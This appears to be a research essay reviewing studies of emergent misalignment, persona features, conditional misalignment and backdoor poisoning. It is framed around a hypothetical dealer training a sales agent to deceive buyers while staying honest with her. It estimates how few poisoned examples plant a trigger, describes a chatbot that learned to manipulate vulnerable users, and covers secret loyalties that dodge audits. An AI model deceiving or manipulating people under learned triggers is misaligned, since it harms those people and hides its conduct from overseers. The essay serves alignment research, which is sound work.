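*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 7 to 27 billion weights. After the models were fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, 17% to 35% of their answers to open-ended questions were misaligned. Features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play had become more active, while features for refusal, safety, empathy and the assistant's own identity had become less active.

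The researchers then steered well-behaved versions of the models with 126 features that looked relevant, and 25 of these caused misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, activates on attempts to put a model into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode. Turning it up made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. In the other three models, steering with randomly chosen features had almost no effect, so disturbing a model's activations isn't enough by itself to cause the misalignment.

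These models also have several switches for harmful character. In Gemma 2, one feature produced megalomania, another produced strict rules about how men and women should behave, and a third produced calls for mass mobilization. In Qwen and Gemma 2, turning down the feature that was best at causing misalignment failed to correct the misaligned models across all three subjects, which suggests that other features caused much of their behavior.

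To find out where the features come from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the ones that activated them most. Many were about villains or about domination and coercive control. Others shared only a tone, such as mockery, or a theme of getting around restrictions. The companies that made the models don't publish their pretraining data, so the researchers used an open collection that probably resembles it. A document can also activate a feature without having helped to create it.

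Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not produce coherent misalignment. But another model also used the documents as seeds to write new questions and answers. After fine-tuning on those, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% when the seeds were random documents. One interpretation from the researchers is that fine-tuning attaches a character from pretraining to the assistant's role. The dealer's transcripts might do this very efficiently because the assistant is the liar in every one.

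### Deleting the weights behind harm

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, studied weights instead of activations. For each weight W, they estimated how deleting it would affect the loss L on harmful answers, using the score

I = W × ∂L/∂W

A negative score means that deleting the weight (setting it to zero) would make the harmful answer less likely. The researchers deleted the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. Deleting 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks. The models kept most of their other abilities but became more likely to refuse harmless requests.

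The researchers identified weights using only malware requests, and those weights also mattered for hate speech and for instructions on causing physical harm. This is the best evidence that different kinds of harm share a mechanism. The mechanism was also easier to separate from ordinary abilities in models that had alignment training, like the model the dealer starts with.

Emergent misalignment depends on a different set of weights from the one behind harmful answers to jailbreaks. Deleting the jailbreak weights did not reduce emergent misalignment. When Orgad and colleagues instead deleted the emergent misalignment weights before fine-tuning a model on bad advice, the model still learned to give the bad advice but showed much less general misalignment. Deleting a set identified from bad advice on one subject usually also reduced the misalignment caused by bad advice on other subjects.

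This difference may matter for the dealer. A model that writes malware on request harms outsiders for its user, while an emergently misaligned model is often malicious toward the user asking it for help. If these behaviors depend on different weights, a model could plausibly do one without the other. But the researchers weren't testing loyalty, and deleting weights shows only that a behavior depends on them. Two behaviors can depend on the same weights without always occurring together.

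### Villain or henchman?

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues holds that training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. In its strictest form, this is Bayes' rule applied to characters:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character)

Suppose that before training, the model gives a 98% probability to an honest assistant, 1% to a crook who cheats everyone, and 1% to a henchman who cheats only for his boss. The honest assistant would tell a given lie to a buyer 1% of the time, and each of the others would tell it 90% of the time. After training on two such lies, the probability of the honest assistant falls to 0.6%, and the other two rise to nearly 50% each. The dealer could get either one, depending on how probable each was before training and on small details of the examples.

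One reason to think that an AI that is ruthless to everyone is easier to train is that people who lie to customers are more likely than others to lie to their employers. Similarly, Marks and colleagues expect that training a model to falsely deny knowing its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives it, would make it more willing to lie in general. They recommend training it to say that it can't share those instructions. Fiction may also make the AI that is ruthless to everyone easier to train. The model learns early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI, and Marks and colleagues point out that many fictional AIs, such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator, are bad role models.

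The case for the henchman is that cruelty and loyalty often go together. A soldier may be merciless to the enemy but willing to die for his comrades, and a politician's fixer may ruin reporters without ever betraying the politician. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that an AI might develop loyalty to its creators by accident, because such loyalty is common among humans and fictional characters, and both are well represented in training data. However, the essay doesn't compare the number of loyal characters with the number of treacherous ones. The dealer also didn't create her agent, so an agent with this kind of loyalty might side with the AI company rather than with her.

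The passages that activate latent #10 include loyal characters as well as selfish ones. The first in OpenAI's list is a wartime transcript in which a German pilot and a corporal laugh about attacks on England, including one on a crowd in a market square. The two men are cruel to the enemy, but nothing in the passage suggests they would betray their own side. One chat example from Wang and colleagues is even closer to the dealer's plan. It sets up a career counselor who will use deception or crime to help the user get rich, whatever the harm to others.

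That counselor is ruthless but loyal, and he activates latent #10, the feature that made GPT-4o act like a power-hungry villain. This is a problem for the dealer because it suggests that training an agent to behave like the counselor could also strengthen the villainous behavior. But it also means that a rise in latent #10 is not in itself a sign of treachery.

The training data are a bigger problem for applying these experiments to the dealer. Bad medical advice and insecure code both harm the user who asked for help, so the models learned to betray the person they were serving, which a loyal henchman would not do. Under the persona selection model, we would therefore expect such data to produce a character that harms everyone. That result is weak evidence about a model that learns to harm outsiders for its user's benefit.

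The dealer may be able to shift the odds toward the henchman by including her orders in the transcripts. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which the training prompts asked for insecure code, and the models did not become broadly misaligned. Their explanation is that writing bad code is a sign of obedience when someone requested it and of malice when no one did. In the example above, suppose the henchman lies 95% of the time when ordered to, and the crook, who is worse at following orders, does so 90% of the time. A hundred such lies would then move the odds from even to about 220 to 1 in favor of the henchman.

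She could also train the model on descriptions of the character she wants. In another experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Documents about an agent that never lies to its owner might work similarly. Real training is messier, and Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict Bayesian version is probably too strong.

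### Distance from the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that misconduct learned in fine-tuning carries over to prompts that resemble the training data and fades as the resemblance weakens. They reject the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona.

They tested this on six open models and four datasets, in 12 combinations. Before any harmful training, they recorded each model's activations on the training prompts and averaged them to find a central point. They then measured how far 822 prompts from real chats lay from that point, as 1 minus the cosine similarity. After the harmful training, another model rated how evil the answers to those prompts were. They sorted the prompts by distance into groups of up to 20, and the groups closer to the central point received answers rated more evil. The Spearman correlation,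 which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, averaged −0.73 across the 12 settings. For the same models before harmful training, it was −0.07.

The format of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote harmful advice as code, or insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, emergent misalignment fell by 52.5% on average.

They also compared the directions that separate misaligned from aligned answers in copies of the Olmo model trained on different datasets. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For medical advice and insecure code, the similarity was −0.04. The copy trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction cut this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code copy's direction instead raised it to 15.3%. This is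 strong evidence against a single off switch that works for every dataset.

Finally, Li and colleagues gave models an evil persona by prompting alone, either telling them to be evil or showing them eight evil answers. The average correlation with distance was −0.08 with the instruction and +0.43 with the examples, compared with −0.75 for fine-tuned models on the same test. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning does something other than switch the model to an evil character.

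I would put less weight on this last result than on the one about directions, if only because the averages hide large differences between models. With the evil instruction, the correlation ranged from −0.66 in Olmo, as strong as after fine-tuning, to +0.69 in Gemma 3.

 

The correlation with distance describes groups of prompts, so single answers are harder to predict. It was also calculated at whichever layer of each model gave the best result. In three of the four datasets, prompts that left more freedom in how to answer also lay closer to the training data, and this freedom may explain part of the pattern. The correlation does not rule out personas either. A villain feature could be more active on prompts like the ones that strengthened it, in which case both Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues would be right.

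The dealer's request for a weekly report looks quite different from a buyer's offer, so lying to buyers may hardly spread to the reports, even if the agent has learned nothing about loyalty. But if she haggles with the agent, her messages will look much like a buyer's, so she could end up with the agent that is deceptive only while bargaining, including when it bargains with her.

### Setting the switch by target

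Even if a model had only one feature for villainy, that feature would not have to be active all the time. The model recomputes the feature's activity at every token, using the whole conversation so far, including any sign of who is writing. An agent selling for a dealer could therefore use the villain feature with every buyer and leave it off with the dealer. It would only need a connection that turns the feature on when the other party is an outsider. Marks and colleagues describe a related possibility, the router view, in which post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing which persona to use. They warn that such a mechanism might not work well in situations unlike its training.

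The steering experiments could not have detected a connection like this. Wang and colleagues and Vetter and colleagues added the same amount of a feature at every token, whoever the model was talking to. This shows the feature's effects but not what can activate it. When they looked for features that had become more active, they averaged over all their test questions, which would hide any difference between kinds of reader.

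Other work suggests that a cue can control a character. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that learned to show an evil character when a short trigger came before the user's prompt. Their scores for the trait rose sharply with the trigger and stayed near normal without it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) objects that such evidence is correlational unless researchers also manipulate the internal direction. The objection applies to the explanation of the behavior, which still depended on the trigger.

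A model may not need new parts to respond to a trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites a study of models that switch languages on a cue. In those models, the parts that responded to the cue overlapped heavily with the parts that normally encode the output language. *LLM Forensics* (2026) distinguishes features that recognize a trigger from features that route the behavior. The dealer's agent could recognize her and still lie to her if nothing connects that recognition to its honesty.

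Ordinary training may make this connection only weakly. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers trained models to misbehave only after a trigger, such as a code string or a particular date, and scored how well the misconduct stayed confined to it. The scores averaged 19.9. Adding a training term that preserved the model's default persona raised them to between 56.6 and 65.4, and the models still misbehaved about as often when the trigger was present. The dealer could check her agent by measuring its villain features separately in conversations with buyers and in reports to her.

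## Fine-tuning experiments: when harm spreads and when it stays with a cue

A villain feature matters to the dealer only if it changes what her agent does. Fine-tuning experiments measure behavior directly. Researchers train a model on one kind of misconduct, then test it in situations the training didn't cover. In some experiments the misconduct spread widely, and in others it appeared only when the prompt contained a particular cue.

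### The insecure-code experiment

The experiment that gave emergent misalignment its name used 6,000 coding tasks. In each one, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant replied with code that had a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks of the same kind.

Betley and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o rated how harmful each answer was. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

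This experiment is the main evidence that training a model to do one narrow kind of harm makes it harmful more generally. All 6,000 training examples showed the assistant doing something harmful, and they fit "harm people" as well as "write insecure code". GPT-4o learned a good deal of the broader behavior. Li and colleagues cite a study arguing that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to the training task.

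Control experiments narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce similar misalignment, so the coding format alone was not responsible. Training on the same insecure code also did not produce it when the user had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues hypothesize that the misalignment depends on the assistant's apparent intent, but they note that large gaps remain in understanding why it occurs.

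The remaining control is the most relevant to the dealer. The researchers trained models to stop refusing harmful requests, and these models complied without becoming broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models, by contrast, usually still refused openly harmful requests but gave malicious answers to innocent ones. A model that helps its user harm other people is closer to a ruthless-but-loyal agent than one that slips flaws into its user's code. But it does harm only on request, whereas the dealer's agent has to decide for itself when a lie would benefit the dealer.

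The eight questions can't show whether a model betrays the person it serves, because the score counts misaligned answers without recording who they would hurt. One misaligned answer encouraged a bored user to try expired medicine, which would hurt the user. Another suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband, which would hurt a third party.

Stopping the training early would not have produced a model that writes insecure code without also becoming misaligned. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, the misalignment scores of copies trained on insecure code and copies trained on secure code began to diverge after about 40 training steps. By then the copies already differed in how often they wrote insecure code, but that behavior was still developing. Misalignment also appeared in the version of the model that had only been pretrained, at a higher rate than in the post-trained version.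 So post-training is not the source of the problem and may offer some protection, although the researchers advise caution about comparing the two rates.

### How much spreads

Later work with more models and more questions makes the spread look less uniform. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested eight kinds of misconduct separately, using 3,202 test items. They left out items on the same subject as the training data. For each kind of misconduct, they calculated

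Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

where r is the share of answers showing it. A model that went from deceiving in 60% of its answers to 72% would score 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.3.

The averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, and the two newest models had the lowest averages. Qwen3.8's result may be misleading. The researchers used LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights, and in 48 of the model's 64 layers those weights did not change the part that passes information between tokens. This may have limited the effect of the training. Still, how far misconduct spreads clearly depends on which model the dealer starts with.

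The original eight questions missed some of the changes. Fine-tuning on insecure code gave an average score of 0.00 on them across the eight models, yet it raised discrimination by 0.18. Fine-tuning on misaligned answers to math problems also gave a score of 0.00 but raised deception by 0.31. The eight questions tracked deception worst, although it rose more than any other behavior in nine of the 13 datasets. Gemma 4 31B looked fairly resistant overall, at 0.079, but its deception score was 0.425. The models already deceived in 46% to 70% of cases before fine-tuning. Even so, a dealer who tested her agent with the eight questions could easily miss an increase in deception, the fault she cares about most.

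Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, studied 24 traits, including some good ones. They changed one trait at a time, by prompting or by training, and measured how the others shifted. The other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the target, in either direction. If that held for the dealer's agent, teaching it to deceive buyers would noticeably change its other traits without giving it a different character.

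The side effects of fine-tuning on a model's other traits are hard to predict. Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts had a correlation of about 0.35 with the results. Running the same training on other models was a better guide, with a correlation of 0.71. Some side effects were counterintuitive. Fine-tuning a model to be more cooperative made it more punitive, more willing to carry out harmful requests, and less caring toward users. The dealer therefore can't assume that loyalty training will have only good side effects.

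### Poisoned fish and code templates

The dealer wants misconduct that depends on a condition, so experiments with conditional data are closer to her case. The cleanest one in *Conditional misalignment* used recipes that included a poisonous ingredient only if the dish contained fish. The safe recipes are contrast examples because they have the same form as the harmful ones but lack the fish.

The researchers trained GPT-4o on a mix in which 20% of the recipes were poisoned, then asked it the standard questions and a sea-themed version of each. It gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. Among the sea-themed versions, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 4.3% when the question was about making quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when it was about choosing historical guests for a seafood dinner. A larger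 share of poisoned recipes produced higher rates.

The contrast examples kept the model well behaved on ordinary questions, but it still learned a broader rule than the one in the data. The cue widened from fish dishes to anything connected with the sea, and the misconduct widened beyond making money to include a poisoned recipe. By analogy, an agent that learns to lie to buyers might become generally malicious whenever prices come up. That could include the dealer's weekly report, which is full of prices.

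A second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, which differ from it in both form and subject. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the helpful conversations removed nearly all of the visible spread. GPT-4o's misalignment on the standard questions stayed below 0.4%, and GPT-4.1's stayed below 2.1%. But when the researchers told the models trained on 90% insecure code to put their answers in a template that looked like code, 25.0% of GPT-4o's answers and 43.3% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned.

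Reducing the share of insecure code to 20% lowered these rates only to 22.3% and 31.2%, probably because the helpful conversations never used the code format and so didn't train the model to behave well in it. The dealer could make the same mistake by adding thousands of friendly chats about the weather. Her agent would pass a general test of character without having learned anything about honesty in sales conversations.

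The order of training also matters. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, only 0.41% of its answers were misaligned even with the code template. That rate is very low, though about ten times the rate without the template. This is mostly good news for a company trying to repair a model, but it also suggests that later training on honest conversations might wear away the deceit the dealer wanted to keep.

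### Telling the model that the act is permitted

Another way to limit the spread is to change the training prompts so that the user wants or allows the bad act. In one version, called inoculation prompting, researchers add the same instruction to every training example and remove it when the model is used.

A simple calculation shows why asking for the insecure code during training might limit the harm. If a model already gives the desired answer with probability p, one training example pushes its output in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose a well-behaved model would write insecure code with probability 0.001 unprompted and 0.9 when asked to. Then 1 − p is 0.999 without the request and 0.1 with it. Training with the request therefore has only about a tenth as much to change, so less of the change can spread to other behavior.

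Permission reduces misalignment on the standard questions, but *Conditional misalignment* found that it can also create a new cue that triggers it. The researchers repeated the experiment in which users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. GPT-4.1 again seemed well behaved on the plain questions. But when the researchers presented the questions as class material, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, even though the prompt said that the answer would contain no deliberate errors. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect, at 0.3%.

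A model trained to misbehave under one instruction can also misbehave under very different ones. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction that it was a malicious, evil assistant. Afterwards, it also gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions, including one that it was a direct, honest assistant. The same instructions had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. In a related test, a model trained to adopt a Hitler persona under a certain condition sometimes adopted it even when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters.

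The less a model has to change, the weaker this side effect seems to be. In one test, GPT-4.1 was trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction that asked for them. After it trained on answers it had written itself, 11.6% of its later answers under that instruction were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after it trained on answers written by Qwen3-32B. In two other models, misalignment with the cue present was also higher the lower the probability the model had initially given the training answers, which fits the calculation above. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment, perhaps because the reasoning explained why a wrong answer was appropriate.

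If the dealer's data include her orders to deceive buyers, they already contain permission for the deception. That should limit how far the harm spreads, which favors the henchman over the crook. But an agent's standing instructions usually stay in place for every conversation, so the order to deceive would still be present when she asks for her Friday report. If the agent has learned to misbehave whenever that order is present, the order won't protect her. It could help the agent tell her apart from buyers only if it were absent from her own conversations with the agent.

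### A cue without any good examples

The recipe experiment leaves it unclear whether the cue or the safe recipes confined the harm. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) trained only on bad advice, and every training prompt told the model to put its answer between start and end tags. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, with and without that instruction.

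| Model | Medical, no cue | Medical, cue | Finance, no cue | Finance, cue | Sports, no cue | Sports, cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0 | 22.8 | 16.25 | 40.00 | 2.50 | 25.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 13.75 | 21.25 | 1.25 | 8.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 | 12.2 | 6.25 | 32.50 | 2.50 | 26.25 |

When the medical data had no tags, misalignment was between 9.5% and 23.5%. With the tags, it almost disappeared unless the test prompt also included a request for them. Adding harmless medical advice to the training data made very little difference. Misalignment was 0.2% to 0.5% without that request and 11.8% to 21.8% with it.

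This result counts against the simplicity argument as a claim about what models learn by default. "Give harmful answers" and "give harmful answers when the prompt mentions the tags" fit the data equally well, and the first is shorter, but the models learned something much closer to the second. The dealer's one-sided data have the same structure if some cue appears in every conversation with a buyer and never in her own messages.

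The linear toy model from the discussion of learning theory shows how this can happen. Suppose every training example activates a shared feature of size 1 and a cue feature of size m. Cases without the cue then receive this fraction of the change:

1 / (1 + m²)

If the cue is as strong as the shared feature, the fraction is a half, which left the agent undecided about lying to the dealer. If the cue is three times as strong, the fraction is a tenth, so the dealer's score rises only from −1 to −0.8 and the agent stays honest with her.

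So it matters how strongly the model detects that it is talking to an outsider. A shared topic evidently contains harm less well than a formatting request does, since harm from training on bad medical advice without tags spread to other topics. It is unknown where the reader's identity falls between the two.

Finance is the subject closest to the dealer's trade, and it leaked the most. Saxena attributes this to ideas like risk and return, which appear throughout general knowledge and make harmful financial advice hard to isolate. The test may also be partly responsible, because one of its eight questions asks how to make a quick buck. A model trained on reckless financial advice can fail that question without its misconduct having spread to a new subject.

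Reworded cues also triggered misalignment. In a test with Qwen, two rewordings of the request for tags produced misalignment rates of 11.2% and 10.0%, compared with 21.8% for the original wording. In another version, the training prompts told the model to begin with "it looks like a duck", and asking it to begin with "it quacks like a duck" was at least as effective at triggering misalignment. Responding to similar cues would help an agent recognize buyers who write in different ways, but it could also lead the agent to treat the dealer as a buyer if she writes like one.

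These low rates are weaker evidence of confinement than they look. Saxena describes 400 answers per condition. Even if none of the 400 were misaligned, the true rate could be as high as about 0.75% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a dealer who receives 52 weekly reports a year has roughly a one-in-three chance of getting at least one that is bad. This calculation assumes that her reports resemble the test questions, which they don't. The finance and sports figures may come from even fewer answers, because all of them are multiples of 1.25%, as they would be with 80 answers. The experiments also used LoRA on three fairly small models, so full fine-tuning or a larger model might give different results.

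### Accidental cues

Training data can also contain cues that nobody meant to include. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The safe advice seemed to repair the model within about 40 examples, and the repair appeared to last, because the second round of risky advice had little effect.

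The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they made the lengths similar, the apparent cure largely disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again. The experiment repaired a single model family and did not test cues, but it shows how the effect of an irrelevant property of the data can be mistaken for a change in character. Li and colleagues' finding that misconduct fades with distance from the training data is consistent with this.

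The dealer's data would have this flaw almost automatically, because her reports are longer than the messages to buyers. She might not notice it until she texted the agent a quick question.

### No direct test with people as the cue

The cues so far have been topics, formats and instructions. For the dealer, the cue would have to be a person's relationship to the agent. No published experiment appears to have trained a model to harm outsiders and then measured whether it also harms its principal, though several come close.

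Huang and colleagues trained agents to protect a principal from an opponent but not to harm the opponent, so there was no ruthlessness to spread. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, varied who benefits from the harm instead of who suffers it. They found that contrast examples helped keep the behavior specific to the intended beneficiary.

Other work shows that a model can behave differently depending on who the user is. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a model with a political slant that appears only when users say they work for the federal government and ask about policy. *Anchoring Bias* (2026) concerns models that become less accurate for one demographic group. Neither paper tests whether cruelty toward one person changes how the model treats another.

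*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that reducing a model's stereotypes along one dimension, such as race, often made its stereotypes worse along another. Religion was especially entangled with the other dimensions. The study was about making models fairer, so it is only an analogy, but it gives some reason to expect a model's treatment of different groups to be linked.

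Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the closest experiment on harm to selected victims, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama 3 8B, a chatbot that already had safety training, and trained it further to win approval from simulated users. In conversations that resembled therapy, some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to do things that would harm them. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the chatbot learned to identify and encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. It could do so even when these users' descriptions did not call them gullible. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored about the same as before the further training.

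This is good evidence that a model can learn to harm some people and spare others, using only hints about who they are. It is weaker evidence of what happens by default, because the other 98% of users did not reward harmful encouragement and so supplied many contrast examples. The chatbot also had no principal apart from its users.

The dealer should still worry, because the chatbot learned to harm the 2% who would reward it for doing so. If she gives higher ratings to reports that leave out bad news, she is in the same position as they are, and an agent trained on her ratings could learn to deceive her while being honest with suspicious buyers.

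Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning one copy of a model on transcripts in which it lies to buyers, and another on the same transcripts with honest replies. The principal would then ask both copies for reports in which a lie would benefit the model. Some of the principal's messages should read like a buyer's, to check whether the model is honest with the principal generally or only when writing reports.

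## How many examples a conditional behavior needs

Until someone runs that test, the best guide to how many examples the dealer would need is research on backdoors, which are behaviors that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present. Security researchers count the training examples a backdoor takes, because a low number means an attacker could plant one easily. An ideal learner needed only four honest reports to learn an exception for the dealer. The counts from real models run from dozens to tens of thousands, but most of them cover much more than the examples needed to learn an exception.

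### A few hundred documents, whatever the size of the corpus

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. The models trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, except for some copies of the two smaller ones, which trained on half or twice as much. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 altered documents at random through this text. Each altered document began with ordinary prose, followed by a fixed trigger and then gibberish. The aim was to make the models write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

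A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough for every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for the one with 13 billion.

To check that the behavior appeared only with its trigger, the researchers had the models continue 300 passages with and without it. They measured the perplexity of the continuations, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 means noticeably worse text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Without the trigger, the models still wrote coherent text.

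A second harmless behavior, switching from English to German, allowed stricter checks. The researchers continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. They counted how often it switched after the trigger, and how often it stayed in English when there was no trigger or only a similar phrase. It stayed in English on ordinary passages. In some runs the similar phrase also made it switch at first, but this soon became rare with further training on ordinary text.

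Fine-tuning took even fewer examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to answer in German after a trigger phrase more than 80% of the time from between 50 and 90 examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these results:

success rate = (2/N)^(0.9^t)

where N is the size of the dataset and t is the number of examples with the trigger. Under this formula, a dataset 100 times larger requires only about five more triggered examples. Other formulas might fit as well, and the step size used in training mattered more than the amount of data. With 1,000 examples in total, the number required varied between 20 and 90 depending on that setting.

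The dealer may need more examples than this, because the researchers counted only those in which the trigger and the behavior appear together. The rest of the corpus, billions of tokens, served as contrast examples that nobody had to write specially. The dealer's fine-tuning data contain only what she puts there, so she has to supply any contrast examples herself. The trigger was also a fixed phrase, which is easier to recognize than a principal. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviors need more examples.

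The German habit also took few examples to remove. After about 100 further examples of German questions with English answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo switched languages less than 30% of the time when the trigger appeared. If an agent can learn whom to be loyal to from a hundred examples, a later round of training might undo that just as quickly.

### What contrast examples contribute

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes another experiment that used a more complicated behavior. Ninety examples made a model answer as Adolf Hitler, but only when the prompt had a particular format. The examples were harmless biographical details, such as the name of his dog, from which the model inferred his identity. They made up about 3% of the data, and the other 3,000 examples were ordinary answers that the model itself had written. Without the ordinary answers, the 90 examples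 produced the persona whether or not the prompt had that format.

The simplicity argument predicts this for one-sided data, and the contrast examples fixed it. The prediction doesn't always hold, since in Saxena's experiments a request for tags largely confined the harm without any contrast examples. The researchers who used the 3,000 examples may also have needed far fewer.

Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in a small image classifier, which involves no personas or language. They trained it on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the bottom right corner and labeled as a seven. The network then labeled 83.5% of digits from 0 to 4 as sevens even without the patch. When they added unpatched digits with correct labels to the training data, the network stopped mislabeling unpatched digits but still mislabeled patched ones.

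Their main experiments with language models come closer to the dealer's problem, because the cue is the user's name. In one, users ask for the name of a bird. The assistant gives a user called Michael a name that went out of use after the 1830s, and gives users called James and Alice names still in use. The researchers then asked general questions on topics such as banking or immigration, and another model judged whether the answers sounded like they came from the 19th century.

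With only the 600 examples for Michael, the judge found a 19th-century persona in at most 10% of the answers to him. Adding 20,000 examples for James and Alice raised this to 71.9% in Qwen3-8B and 77.3% in Gemma 3 4B, while the average for the other two names never exceeded 6.1%. The judge was lenient, since a person who checked 220 of the answers it had accepted found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of them. The rest contained old-fashioned fragments, which also appeared only for Michael.

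So contrast examples can stop a behavior from leaking, and in this case they also made it appear in new situations where it was supposed to, even though none of the examples contained it. If the dealer adds honest conversations, her agent might therefore become more deceptive toward buyers in situations her data never covered.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. In the examples for Michael, the task (naming birds) and the cue (his name) always occur together, so either could account for the old-fashioned answers. The task is much more prominent, so training credits the task. Examples of the same task without the cue rule out that explanation and leave the name. The share of the behavior that the model credits to the cue is

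L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p is the number of examples with the cue, and n_c is the number of contrast examples. The value q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the contrast examples match the cued ones apart from the cue. The constant a measures how hard it is for training to link the behavior to the task, and c, which is much larger, measures how hard it is to link the behavior to the cue.

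In the dealer's case, the task is haggling and the cue is that the reader is a buyer. Suppose she has 5,000 transcripts of the agent lying to buyers, and her contrast examples show it haggling honestly with her. The table uses the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, with q = 1. The last column gives the share credited to the task, calculated from the same model, which would leak when she haggles with her own agent.

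| Honest haggling examples | Deceit credited to "this is a buyer" | Deceit credited to "this is haggling" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 76% | 1% |

If her contrast examples were weekly reports, which have little in common with haggling, q might be 0.1 and she would need ten times as many for the same effect. Friendly chats about the weather might have a q near zero and almost no effect. The constants are invented, so the table shows only how the quantities are related. The model also doesn't explain some of the results. In a related experiment, for instance, Gemma needed no contrast examples to learn a behavior tied to the user's name once it had about 50,000 examples with the cue.

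Close matches were useful contrast examples across the experiments. For the old-fashioned bird names, the best ones were the modern names of the same birds, and general instructions and answers had no effect. For an AI working for a tractor dealer, the equivalent would be the same offer on the same tractor, answered deceptively when it comes from a buyer and truthfully when it comes from the dealer.

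In the related experiment, the researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for Michael. They then trained a new model on these lists, which contained no words. When it trained on 5,000 of them alone, the new model never answered Michael in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, it answered him in German 72.0% of the time.

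One model could also learn five conditions at once, each linking a name to a language. It learned all five in every run when the names suited the languages, as with Wilhelm for German and Pierre for French. When the names were Kevin, Brian, Nancy, Gary and Susan, it learned only the conditions for German and French. A condition therefore seems easier to learn when the model already associates the cue with the behavior. This may help with the dealer, because ordinary text is full of employees who tell the boss what they wouldn't tell a customer.

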